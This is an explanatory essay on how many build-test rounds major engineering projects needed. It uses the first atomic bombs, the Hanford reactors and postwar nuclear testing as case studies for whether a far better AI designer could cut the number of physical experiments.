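# How many attempts major engineering projects needed, and whether better design reduced them

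## What counts as an attempt, and why the number matters for AI

Engineers usually develop a new machine, drug or material by designing it, making it, testing it and correcting the design, then repeating the cycle. The number of times a project must go through this build-test loop largely determines how long the project takes. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how far that number could fall. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence (an AI that reasons far better than any person) to need few experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts that ideas will become easy to produce but that, for much of science, "the lab sets the pace".

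Past projects are relevant to AI because people have also become better designers over time. If better theory and calculation reduced the number of physical trials, a far better designer might reduce it much further. If they didn't, that designer would still spend most of a project waiting for results. The research organisation Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to develop. Counting trials is one way to study that difficulty, though the count depends heavily on what one calls an attempt.

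### One pump, three counts

In an invented example, a firm designs a pump to drain a flooded mine. Its engineers cast 40 impellers (the spinning wheel that drives the water) in four batches of ten, changing the shape after each batch. Meanwhile, they test 150 sample sealing rings on a rig, all at the same time. They then build a one-third-scale pump and run it three times, altering the casing between runs. Finally, they lower the full-size pump into the mine and switch it on, and it works.

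That took one attempt if only the run in the mine counts, and 194 if every impeller, every ring and every run of the model counts too. On eight occasions the engineers had to wait for a result before they could go on: four batches of impellers, three runs of the model and the run in the mine, with the rings tested alongside the impellers. All three numbers are correct, but someone who believes that good design works first time will quote the one, while someone who believes that engineering is trial and error will quote the 194.

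The run in the mine is a full-scale attempt, a trial of the complete system under the conditions in which it must work. The other 193 trials are component tests, which are trials of a part, a scale model or any other stand-in for the complete system. A round is one pass through the build-test loop, however many items the engineers test in it, so the rings took one round and the impellers four. Cycle time is the calendar time one round takes. The firm also had a first-attempt success, because its first full-scale attempt did what the firm wanted. The number of earlier component tests doesn't affect this.

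A workshop exercise shows how much a single attempt can depend on those earlier tests. In *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, a dialogue based on real sessions, participants must say where to place a cup on the floor so that a metal ball lands in it after rolling down a toy-car ramp and off the edge. They get one run from the top of the ramp to the floor, but they may measure anything and test parts of the course beforehand. Alison calculates the answer from textbook mechanics. She corrects for the ball's rotation but decides that the bending of the ramp can't matter much, and the ball misses the cup. Robert films the ball rolling to the bottom of the ramp, works out its speed from the frames, repeats the measurement and gets the ball in. Both had one full-scale attempt, but Robert had measured the speed that Alison miscalculated.

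One reader objected that letting the ball run the whole length of the ramp felt like cheating, and the organiser agreed that the task looked much harder without that run. The objection has some force, because a component test can resemble the complete system so closely that the "first attempt" after it is more like a repeat.

### From rounds to calendar time

A rough formula connects the count with the calendar:

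project time = number of successive rounds × (design time + build-and-test time)

"Successive" matters, because rounds that run side by side, like the rings and the impellers, add nothing to the total. Suppose that each of the pump's eight rounds takes three weeks of design and five weeks of building and testing. Four kinds of improvement would then shorten the project:

| Change to the pump project | Calculation | Weeks |
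|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × (3 + 5) | 64 |
| Faster thinking: design takes almost no time | 8 × (0 + 5) | 40 |
| Faster tests: one week in place of five | 8 × (3 + 1) | 32 |
| More tests in parallel: all 40 impellers in one batch | 5 × (3 + 5) | 40 |
| Fewer rounds: half as many | 4 × (3 + 5) | 32 |

Real rounds differ in length, and designers often start on the next version before the last results are in, so the formula gives only a first approximation, but it is good enough to show how far faster thinking can shorten a project. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the same supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the thinking speed of a superintelligence at 10,000 times the human rate or more. At that rate, three weeks of design would take three minutes, but the pump would still take 40 weeks.

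Computer scientists call this ceiling Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on processors working in parallel. If a share *f* of a job runs *N* times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*) times faster, which never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*) however large *N* is. Design makes up three eighths of the pump project, so faster thinking alone can speed the project up by a factor of at most 1.6. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI agents, with human judgement as the part that does not speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point and illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

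Faster tests reduce the other term in the bracket. Better instruments help, as do robots that run a laboratory overnight, and a simulation can sometimes replace the physical test. But some processes have a minimum duration. Google DeepMind's examples are cells, which need time to grow, and chemical reactions, which need time to finish.

Testing in parallel saves time only when it merges several rounds into one. If the firm casts all 40 impellers at once, it can't use results from the first ten to design the other 30, so it may need several hundred to find an equally good shape. It also needs enough rigs to test them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that some kinds of technological progress may have to wait until industry has built more experimental equipment. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra rigs don't help. For this reason, Dario Amodei,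 the head of the AI company Anthropic, allows in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce.

The remaining factor is the number of rounds, which is what most of the disagreement about AI is about. Thinking faster doesn't directly change this number, but thinking better might. A designer can re-examine old data, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes, or devise one test that settles several questions together. A designer can also leave a margin, which is spare capacity that keeps a design working if a prediction turns out wrong. If a pump's motor is twice as strong as the calculation requires, its designers don't have to know the exact friction in the pipe. Yudkowsky and Soares take this idea a long way. In their version, a designer lists the ten best guesses about how the world works,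 builds a device that works under all of them, and skips the tests. Margin adds expense and weight, though, and some machines have room for very little of it. Better thinking also can't give a model a measurement that nobody has made, as DeBardeleben (2026), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. It is an open question how often existing data already imply the missing measurement.

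### The 1/p rule and its limits

The number of attempts also depends on chance. Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before. Then the average number of attempts up to and including the first success, *E*, is 1/*p*. The team always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and still needs *E* more on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

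With a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt, a team needs five attempts on average. But about a third of such teams will still have no success after five attempts, and about one in ten will have none after ten, so a single run of failures, long or short, is weak evidence of how good a design was. Better design saves the most attempts when *p* is low. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 saves three attempts on average, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 saves less than one.

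Component tests help by raising *p*. If a machine has 100 parts that must all work, and each is 99% reliable, the whole machine works 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and the rule gives an average of 2.7 full-scale attempts. If each part is 99.9% reliable, the machine works 90% of the time and the average falls to 1.1. This calculation assumes that parts fail independently and that running them together causes no new faults, but finding such faults is a major reason for full-scale attempts.

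The 1/*p* rule overestimates the number of attempts needed when engineers learn from each failure. If the chance of success is 0.2 on the first attempt, 0.5 on the second and 0.8 from the third onwards, the average is 2.3 attempts, compared with 5 if the chance stays at 0.2. The rule can also underestimate the number. If every version shares one hidden flaw, the true *p* is zero and repetition achieves nothing until someone finds the flaw.

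In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether chance or learning better explained success after repeated failure. They used three large collections of attempts: 776,721 applications for American medical research grants, the records of 58,111 startup companies, and 170,350 terrorist attacks. If only chance mattered, the last failure before a success should look no better than the first. It did look better in all three collections, so people were learning something. But learning should also make long runs of failure rarer than chance alone would, and they were more common than chance would predict.

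They explain this by treating an attempt as a set of parts. For each part, a person either reuses the best version from the last few attempts or makes a new one of unpredictable quality. People who draw on more than a threshold number of past attempts improve steadily, while those who draw on fewer stall, even when the two groups look alike at the start. Those who eventually succeeded also took less and less time between failures, so cycle time, which is a constant in the formula above, can shrink with practice. Grants, companies and attacks differ greatly from pumps, so the exact curves may not apply to engineering, but it is probably still a mistake to assume that *p* is fixed or that learning is automatic.

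### Reading the historical record

Histories of technology mostly follow people who eventually succeeded, so they undercount failed attempts. In the same data, Yin and colleagues found that the people who never succeeded were roughly as numerous as those who did, and had failed about as many times before they stopped. Counts of the attempts needed to develop the pump will omit the three rival firms that tried to drain the mine and went bankrupt. Writers who draw lessons from past inventions tend to admit this problem. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts, in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), warns of obvious biases in how his examples came to his attention. Epoch AI concedes that its cases of successful long-range engineering forecasts might look much less encouraging alongside all the failed ones.

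Cost also distorts the count, because teams run as many trials as are worthwhile, which may be many more than they need. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software, where programmers try things constantly because a change costs almost nothing, with space probes, where engineers work hard to get everything right before launch. The larger number of trials in software doesn't show that programmers understand their craft less well.

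Thomke (1998), in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products*, compared similar electronics projects that used either programmable chips, which made new prototypes cheap, or chips custom-made for their application. The designers with programmable chips built many prototypes and were 2.2 times as efficient, measured in person-months. Thomke attributed over 43% of the difference to how the two groups experimented. INFORMS's *GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998) explains that simulation finds errors cheaply at first but then finds fewer and fewer, so past a certain point building and testing a prototype is more efficient. Counting only prototypes would therefore make the more efficient group look like the worse designers. Conversely, a team with scarce materials may make very few full-scale attempts but spend years testing components instead.

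The number of attempts also depends on what counts as working. When Robert's ball reached the cup, it struck the back and knocked it over, and the organiser ruled that a success. Korzekwa observes that the first version of a new technology is nearly always terrible. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic crash-landed in Ireland, and the first telegraph cable across it took a day to carry a short message and failed for good within three weeks. Both are remembered as achievements. If the cable's sponsors had asked in advance for a year of service, the same cable would be a failed attempt and the count would start again with the next one. The count should therefore use the standard the team set before the trial, if a record of it survives. If no record survives, or if the team changed its mind afterwards, the count should be given both ways.

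## The first atomic bombs, 1943 to 1945

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico opened in spring 1943 to design an atomic bomb for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime nuclear programme. Its scientists set off the first nuclear explosion on 16 July 1945, in a desert test called Trinity. American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. All three devices exploded, and theorists had calculated much about them before the laboratory had more than specks of plutonium. People therefore sometimes cite the bombs as machines that worked on the first attempt through calculation alone.

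If only full-scale attempts count, the record seems to bear this out:

| Design | Material | Full-scale attempts by August 1945 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin Man (gun) | Plutonium | 0 | Abandoned in July 1944 |
| Little Boy (gun) | Uranium | 1 (Hiroshima) | Exploded |
| Fat Man (implosion) | Plutonium | 2 (Trinity, Nagasaki) | Both exploded |

Three successes in three attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each device had only a 50% chance of working, all three would have worked one time in eight. The table also leaves out the component tests, and one of its three designs never reached a full-scale attempt.

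The explosion in each design comes from a chain reaction. An atom of uranium or plutonium splits and releases neutrons, which split more atoms. The reaction keeps going only if enough material is in one place, an amount called the critical mass. A gun bomb holds the material in two pieces, each too small to sustain the reaction, and fires one into the other. An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze the material until it is dense enough to react.

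### Little Boy

Nobody set off a Little Boy before Hiroshima, mainly because there was no uranium-235, the bomb's fuel, to spare for a test. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), a single Little Boy would use all the uranium-235 that the project had purified by then. The single attempt in the table therefore partly reflects this shortage.

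Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, attributes the scientists' confidence in the bomb to rigorous testing of every component, not just to mathematical theory (*Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, 2020). Staff ran many tests on bombs that had most of their parts but no uranium. They also put models of the gun assembly in water, in case an aircraft had to drop the bomb in the sea.

The Dragon experiment came closest to testing the nuclear explosion itself. The experimenters dropped a slug of a uranium compound through the middle of an almost critical stack of the same compound. While the slug was passing through, the assembly was more than critical and the chain reaction grew very quickly. The group had first run several tests to make sure that the slug wouldn't swell and stick. On 18 January 1945 the experiment produced strong bursts of neutrons. *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the laboratory's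 official wartime history, gives a peak power of up to twenty million watts. It also calls the Dragon the first controlled reaction to grow on prompt neutrons alone, meaning those that an atom releases at the instant it splits. A bomb explodes too fast to use any others, so the Dragon briefly produced the process that the theorists had been calculating.

Dick Malenfant, a retired Los Alamos physicist, told Carr that these experiments were the final verification that Little Boy would work. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, also reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, saw no reason to test the gun bomb because its components had been tested. It gives the Dragon as an example.

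Carr goes further and calls the bomb's success a mathematical certainty, which overstates the case because the calculations had relied heavily on measurement. Estimates of the critical mass changed greatly during the project. In 1942 two young theorists at Berkeley, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, improved the theory of how neutrons spread through a mass of uranium. According to Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, their group concluded that a gun bomb would need a critical mass up to six times as large as some earlier estimates. Surprises continued even after the theory had improved. One experimenter lost a little of his hair after a safety test at Los Alamos, in which water rising around a large amount of enriched uranium made it critical sooner than expected.

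Little Boy's simple design let its designers check the bomb almost completely in parts, but it also made the bomb waste a lot of uranium. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, calls it reliable but "terribly inefficient", and quotes a laboratory memo's warning that units would be available too rarely to have much military effect.

### The plutonium gun

The original plan was to build a second gun bomb, Thin Man, with plutonium instead of uranium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors can make it from ordinary uranium. When Los Alamos opened, no experiment had yet confirmed that plutonium releases enough neutrons for a bomb. The government relied on theory and decided to build the very expensive production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, anyway. In July 1943 physicists at Los Alamos confirmed the theory by testing an almost invisible speck of plutonium, which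 they found releases slightly more neutrons than uranium.

The gun was a harder problem. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the two pieces have fully come together, so that the bomb blows itself apart with little force. Designers call this predetonation. Plutonium was expected to produce more stray neutrons than uranium, so Thin Man had to fire its projectile faster, close to the limit for standard guns. Chemists set out to purify plutonium to within a few parts per million, because certain impurities also produce neutrons.

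Some heavy atoms split without being hit by a neutron, and such splits also had to be rare. Physicists measured the rate in plutonium and found it low enough. But their samples came from cyclotrons, particle accelerators that could make only tiny amounts. The plutonium for the bomb would come from reactors, where neutrons would bombard it much more heavily.

The first warning came from measurements for a uranium hydride bomb, a design the laboratory later gave up. They suggested that an atom could quite often absorb a neutron without splitting. In a reactor, that would turn some of the plutonium into a heavier form, plutonium-240, and the share would grow with longer exposure. *Technical Review to August 1944*, another chapter of the official history, describes the fear that this form might split spontaneously at a high rate. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group examined the first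 reactor-made plutonium, which came from a plant in Tennessee. By July it was beyond doubt that Thin Man would go off before its two pieces had properly met.

Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another huge separation plant, and there was no time to build one, so the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun.

So theory predicted the troublesome ingredient, but nobody could say how much trouble it would cause until a reactor had made some. This is the kind of missing measurement that DeBardeleben says better thinking can't supply. The case also shows a weakness of component tests, since the cyclotron samples were a good substitute for the real material except in the one respect that mattered. A more careful designer might have suspected the samples earlier and asked for a longer irradiation. That would have revealed the problem some months sooner, but it would still have required a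 reactor.

The work on Thin Man helped Little Boy. By August 1944 the laboratory had thoroughly proved Thin Man's fast gun in test firings, so Little Boy's slower uranium gun could go ahead without meeting any new basic difficulty. Some of the failures that led to Little Boy's clean record therefore occurred during the work on Thin Man.

### Implosion

Los Alamos had kept working on implosion as a backup. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist, had started small experiments with explosives around metal cylinders in 1943. That autumn the mathematician John von Neumann argued that much larger charges could compress the metal and save scarce material. Implosion was also much faster than a gun, so it could bring the plutonium together before stray neutrons set off the chain reaction too early. After Thin Man failed, implosion was the only practical way to use plutonium, though *Technical Review to August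 1944* describes the evidence for it at that point as not very good.

The main difficulty was symmetry. An explosion spreads outwards from where it starts, so setting off a charge at several points produces several waves that collide. The theorists had assumed a perfectly even wave closing in on the centre, and the experimenters hoped that a number of evenly spaced starting points would come close enough. But when they managed to photograph imploding cylinders, they saw jets of material shooting ahead of the rest. They weren't sure the jets were real, and one suggestion was that they were optical illusions. Later photographs of imploding hemispheres removed the last doubt that the jets were real.

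In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, with one new division to study it and another to develop the explosives. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021) counts hundreds of experiments over the following months before the explosives division had a promising arrangement. *Engineering against the clock* (Seyl, 2025) describes the work as an exhaustive process of "modeling and trial and error".

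Much of this effort went into finding ways to observe an implosion, which is over in millionths of a second and destroys whatever is near it. Separate groups developed X-ray, magnetic and electrical methods at the same time, and another group borrowed a betatron, a machine that produces very penetrating rays, from the University of Illinois. Some of these attempts failed too. One group spent months trying to follow large implosions with X-rays and a grid of tiny radiation counters, but the laboratory stopped the work in March 1945 because the betatron could provide much the same information.

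In the radioactive-lanthanum (RaLa) tests, the experimenters placed a small, intensely radioactive source inside a metal ball that stood in for the plutonium, and surrounded the ball with explosives. Detectors outside, which were destroyed in every test, recorded the gamma rays that got through. As the explosion squeezed the ball, the denser metal absorbed more of the rays, so the fall in the signal showed how much the ball had been compressed. By comparing detectors on different sides, the group could also tell how even the compression was.

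The early shots gave erratic results because the first detonating system didn't set off all the explosives at quite the same moment. A shot in mid-December 1944 gave the first definite evidence that a solid ball had been compressed. New electric detonators, which the group first used on solid balls in February 1945, made the compression stronger and more even. By the end of that month the laboratory had settled the main design.

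*The Bayo Canyon/radioactive lanthanum (RaLa) program*, a Los Alamos report, gives a total of 254 RaLa tests from September 1944 to March 1962. Only about 125 of them took place before 1950, and only some of those came before Trinity. The total also covers work on later weapons, so it is too high a count for the first bombs.

*Weapon Physics Division* records that the explosives workshop made some 20,000 castings good enough for experiments in eighteen months, and many more that inspectors rejected. Most were parts for tests, so they do not represent 20,000 attempts at an implosion. The laboratory had little existing practice to draw on, because ordinary munitions factories had never needed precise explosives, and the staff had to learn for themselves how to cast large pieces without flaws.

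The hundreds of experiments also weren't hundreds of successive rounds, because the groups worked in parallel at different sites, on different questions, often with charges of different sizes. But some of the work had to be done in sequence. To turn the spreading waves into one converging wave, the designers used explosive "lenses", blocks that bend a blast wave roughly as a glass lens bends light. Brown and Borovina note that the wartime scientists could determine one property of these lenses, the equivalent of the refractive index of glass, only by repeated experiment. They had to make a lens, fire it, correct the figure and make another.

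### What calculation contributed

The laboratory's first computers were people, a group that eventually numbered 25, many of them wives of the scientists or members of the Women's Army Corps. They used desk calculators, split each problem into small steps and did the important sums twice. This was good enough for many jobs, but they could not do a realistic calculation of an implosion.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, had ordered punched-card machines from IBM for calculations on the awkward shapes inside the gun bomb, but he now had a better use for them in simulating implosion. Each card held part of the state of the imploding material, and each pass of the deck through the machines advanced the simulation by one small time step. Before the machines arrived, the physicist Richard Feynman and his colleagues tested the method with the human computers, who each did one operation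 and passed an index card to the next person. They worked as fast as the machines were predicted to. Lewis writes that in a later race against the real machines, the people and the machines stayed nearly level for two days, until the people got tired.

The first implosion problem took three months. Feynman thought the soldiers operating the machines were slow partly because nobody had told them what the work was for, and he got permission to tell them. They then began to improve the procedure themselves. With cards of different colours, they could run two or three problems at once so no machine stood idle. Later problems took about three weeks each. The group finished eight problems by the end of 1944 and seventeen more in 1945.

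Simulations were scarcer than real tests, which is odd by modern standards. The laboratory could fire hundreds of real charges in the time it took to calculate a couple of dozen implosions. But the calculations showed conditions that the experimenters couldn't produce without plutonium, and the laboratory used the results mainly to choose between designs.

The most important choice was to make the core solid. Until late 1944 the scientists had concentrated on a hollow ball of plutonium, which was expected to compress more but could collapse unevenly. In September 1944 the theorist Robert Christy proposed a solid ball, which gave up some performance but was much less vulnerable to jets and uneven collapse. Lewis credits the simulations with helping to rule out the hollow core, because they indicated that asymmetries might stop it from coming together at all. Simulations of the solid core looked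 better, and more detailed runs then predicted a good yield.

Calculation contributed substantially to that decision, but so did experiment. Photographs had revealed the asymmetries while the theory still assumed an even wave, and the RaLa shots were needed to show that a solid ball would compress. The solid core also required less from both theory and experiment, because a design that could tolerate the jets didn't require anyone to predict them exactly.

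Experiments also improved the calculations. In April 1945 the betatron group began a systematic study of compression with scaled-down charges. The results scattered more than expected, but the average compression was close to the theoretical prediction. By June the group had reduced the scatter enough for the theorists to correct the constants in their theory of the bomb.

Before the laboratory's small research reactor, the Water Boiler, started up in May 1944, the theorists also predicted its critical mass almost exactly. They said this was partly luck, because some of their assumptions had been blind guesses and the measurements they used later changed.

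### Trinity

Component tests could not fully prove that implosion would work. The bomb's initiator had to release neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. *Weapon Physics Division* explains that no proof of the initiator could be complete, because only the bomb itself would reproduce the conditions in which it had to work. Component tests also could not fully prove the assembled device, because all its parts had to work together.

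Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of Trinity, gave two reasons for a full test. The step from partial experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous, and if the first trial took place over Japan and failed, the enemy might recover the plutonium. The second reason has nothing to do with engineering. If a failure over Japan had been less dangerous, the army might have first tried the plutonium bomb at full scale in combat, as it did with Little Boy.

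The test would also use up scarce plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, at first agreed to it only on condition that the scientists could recover the plutonium if the device failed. They commissioned Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel that cost 12 million dollars, to contain the blast of the ordinary explosives. In March 1945 they decided not to use it, because they had grown more confident, more plutonium was on the way, and an explosion inside Jumbo would have spoiled most of the measurements. By then, according to *Weapon Physics Division*, the staff worried less about complete failure than about a weak explosion that they couldn't explain.

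They held two large rehearsals. On 7 May, at the test site, they blew up about 100 tons of TNT mixed with some radioactive material to calibrate the instruments and study how fallout would spread. A stray electrical signal set off the charge a quarter of a second early and some of the data were lost, but the rehearsal exposed the fault before the bomb test.

The other rehearsal came two days before Trinity, when Edward Creutz fired a full-size copy of the device, without plutonium, at Los Alamos. It counts here as a component test, though it was about as close to the complete system as the laboratory could get. There weren't enough good castings for both devices, so George Kistiakowsky, head of the explosives division, spent most of a night repairing faulty ones with a dentist's drill. The first analysis of Creutz's data indicated that Trinity would fail.

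Bethe rechecked the data over the next few hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Age Begins 75 Years Ago* reports that he found an error in the calculation and concluded that the device should work after all. If he had missed the error, the team might have reworked a sound design, so his correct reading of the test may well have saved an attempt.

Bethe's correction didn't calm everyone. According to the Nuclear Museum, several failed preliminary tests were among the officials' greatest worries that week. Kistiakowsky bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion would work. The physicist Norman Ramsey reportedly bet at one point on a yield of zero.

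Kistiakowsky won his bet that the Trinity device would work. The first chemical analysis of the debris put the yield at about 18,000 tons of TNT, more than many people had expected, and later estimates are higher. Trinity succeeded on the first attempt, and the Nagasaki bomb, a combat version of the same device, also worked.

With hindsight, the laboratory could have skipped Trinity, because the test exposed no fault that would have stopped the next bomb from working. A designer who had known this beforehand could have saved several kilograms of plutonium and months of preparation. This gives some support to the view that better intelligence would reduce the number of full-scale attempts. But the same designer probably could not have skipped the component tests. Experiments revealed the jets, the uneven detonation and the behaviour of reactor-made plutonium, and each of these findings changed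 the design of the bomb.

### Extra fuel tubes at Hanford

The reactors that made the plutonium, by contrast, did not need a redesign when the designers' predictions proved wrong. Each reactor was a large block of graphite with horizontal tubes for uranium fuel. Physicists in Chicago had calculated that about 1,500 tubes would be enough. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plant, added more in the corners of the block, for a total of 2,004.

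In late September 1944 the operators started the first of these, the B Reactor, with fewer than half of its tubes loaded. It ran normally for a few hours. Then its power began to fall, although nobody had changed anything, and by the next evening the chain reaction had stopped. After some hours it could run again, but then the same thing happened.

The physicist John Wheeler, who was at Hanford, worked out the cause from the timing. When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments turn into xenon-135 after several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons very strongly, and as it built up, it took the neutrons that the chain reaction needed. Half of it decays in about nine hours, so the reactor recovered after it had been off for a while. Nobody had known how strongly xenon-135 absorbed neutrons. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power, or for too short a time, to make the problem obvious. When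 Walter Zinn ran a research reactor near Chicago at full power for long enough, he found the effect there too.

The engineers solved the problem by loading more tubes. The additional uranium supplied enough neutrons to keep the reaction going despite the xenon, and by the end of December the B Reactor was running with all 2,004 tubes. If the reactors had been built with only 1,500 tubes, the engineers would probably have had to rebuild them while Los Alamos was waiting for the plutonium.

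Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Richard Rhodes, in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1987), gives it to Wheeler, who had worried that some product of fission might poison the reactor and had advised DuPont to add tubes. Other accounts name George Graves, a DuPont engineer who insisted on the extra tubes while some of the Chicago scientists thought them a waste of time and money. Both versions could be partly true, since a company that already liked caution would have been quick to act on Wheeler's advice. But in Rhodes's version the margin came from a theorist who suspected a particular problem without being able to calculate it, while in the others it came from an engineer who assumed the calculation had left something out.

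Either way, the 504 extra tubes solved a problem that nobody had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares carry this idea much further with their designer who builds for ten guesses at once. The Hanford tubes show that the idea can work on a real machine, but also that it has limits. A third more fuel could overcome any unexpected loss of neutrons up to a certain size, whatever the cause, but it could not fix a different kind of problem, such as a leak in the cooling system.

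Thin Man's designers had run into an unexpected problem only two months earlier, but their design had no such margin. The gun already fired at close to the highest speed they could get, so when the plutonium turned out to need a much higher one, they couldn't just raise the speed the way the Hanford engineers loaded more tubes.

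## Nuclear weapons and laser fusion after 1945: how far computation replaced testing

The wartime designers had enough material for only a handful of full-scale attempts. Once that shortage eased, the United States could test freely, and by its official count it carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between Trinity in July 1945 and the last one in September 1992. Over the same period, its weapons laboratories went from punched cards to supercomputers, so the test record is a good place to look for evidence of whether calculation can replace physical trials.

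Not all of the 1,054 tests were attempts to make a bomb work. Some measured what an explosion does to military equipment, and others checked safety or explored using nuclear explosives in civil engineering. The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* (2002) reports that only a small fraction of the warhead designs tested were identical to designs that entered service.

### Early predictions

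Calculation stopped at least one bad design before anyone built it. In 1950 two mathematicians at Los Alamos, Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, checked by hand Edward Teller's design for a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing hydrogen. They found that the design probably wouldn't work, and calculations on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, pointed to the same conclusion. The laboratory turned to a different design, which succeeded in its first full-scale test in November 1952.

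Other predictions went wrong. A second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952 and tested its first two devices the following spring. Both used uranium hydride, which Los Alamos had abandoned during the war. Each yielded the equivalent of about 200 tons of TNT, well short of what the designers wanted, and the first left part of its steel tower standing.

On 1 March 1954, Castle Bravo, a Los Alamos hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, yielded fifteen megatons, when its designers had expected about six. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react, but it did react and added greatly to the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

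The surprise at Castle Bravo came from an error in the nuclear data used in the calculation, which a laboratory measurement of the reaction might have prevented but a faster computer would not have. This gives some support to the idea that a more careful designer could avoid surprises, but only by asking for another component test.

### How many tests a new warhead needed

Most estimates of the number of tests per warhead date from the last years of testing or just after. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, estimates half a dozen or more for a new American warhead. Garwin (1997), in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, gives about six for each American model and a reported 22 for each French one. American designers may have used fewer partly because they could draw on several times as many earlier tests as the French.

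In *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, the Livermore physicist Kidder (1991) allowed three tests to develop a new warhead and one to check the first units from the production line, with a fifth in reserve. Restarting production of an existing warhead might take only one test, and adapting one to a different missile might take two or three. These minimums assumed no unexpected difficulties, but they were higher for warheads that differed more from a tested design.

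The number of tests per year fell from 96 in 1962 to six in 1992, but it is hard to tell whether the number per warhead fell as computers improved. The laboratories were also developing fewer new weapons by 1992, and the National Academies describe a plateau in the 1970s and early 1980s, when designs were approaching the limits set by physics. A team making small changes to a mature design should need fewer tests even if its computers stay the same.

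Designers may also have used their better predictions to build more demanding weapons. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) explain in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that Livermore's designers usually predicted the first test of a new device correctly. Experienced people made or reviewed each prediction, and the first version had plenty of margin. The device sometimes fell short later, when designers cut the margin to suit it to a particular weapon or tested it under extreme conditions. Two production warheads, the W68 and the W84, gave lower yields than experienced designers had predicted from the specifications, and the laboratory still couldn't explain why.

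Miller and colleagues were arguing against tighter limits on testing, so they had a reason to emphasise surprises. Their account may still explain why the count could stay near six for decades. More accurate prediction lets a designer either run fewer tests or work with less margin, and the armed forces' demand for small, light warheads favoured less margin.

### First tests in other countries

Countries that came later had less experience and often much less computing power, yet most of their first tests worked:

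| Country | First test | Result | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Worked | Spies had supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb |
| Britain | 1952 | Worked | British scientists had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1960 | Worked | Little direct help |
| China | 1964 | Worked | Soviet training and equipment until about 1960 |
| India | 1974 | Exploded, but many outside estimates are below the announced yield | Reactor technology from abroad |
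| Pakistan | 1998 | Exploded, but outside estimates are below the announced yield | Reportedly a Chinese design |
| North Korea | 2006 | Under one kiloton, against a reported forecast of four | Uncertain |

Borrowed knowledge explains much of this, most clearly in the Soviet case, where the first bomb was close to a copy. France is harder to explain this way, but even a country without spies knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible, which the people at Los Alamos had not known when they started. A government could also keep quiet about a test that produced nothing, so the table may leave out some failures.

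Britain's hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because an American law of 1946 had cut off most of the exchange of nuclear secrets. The British knew such a bomb was possible, but they had to work out for themselves how to make it. Their first attempt, in May 1957, yielded about 0.3 megatons, when they had hoped for one megaton. A revised version in June yielded less. A third design exceeded one megaton in November.

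South Africa built six bombs without a full-scale test, and Israel is not known to have carried one out. Fetter wrote in 1992 that experts generally agreed a country could have high confidence in a simple first bomb without testing it, thanks to better computer models, better nuclear data and non-nuclear experiments. Fetter also thought that every nuclear power except the United States had made its first test as much to announce the bomb as to check the design. Garwin was more doubtful that real organisations would trust a stock of untested implosion bombs, and expected them to have very little confidence in an untested hydrogen bomb. Both could be right, because the people responsible for a sound design may still want to test it.

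### Maintaining warheads without testing them

After 1992 the American laboratories could no longer carry out full-scale nuclear tests. They stopped designing new warheads and focused on maintaining the existing ones, under a programme called stockpile stewardship.

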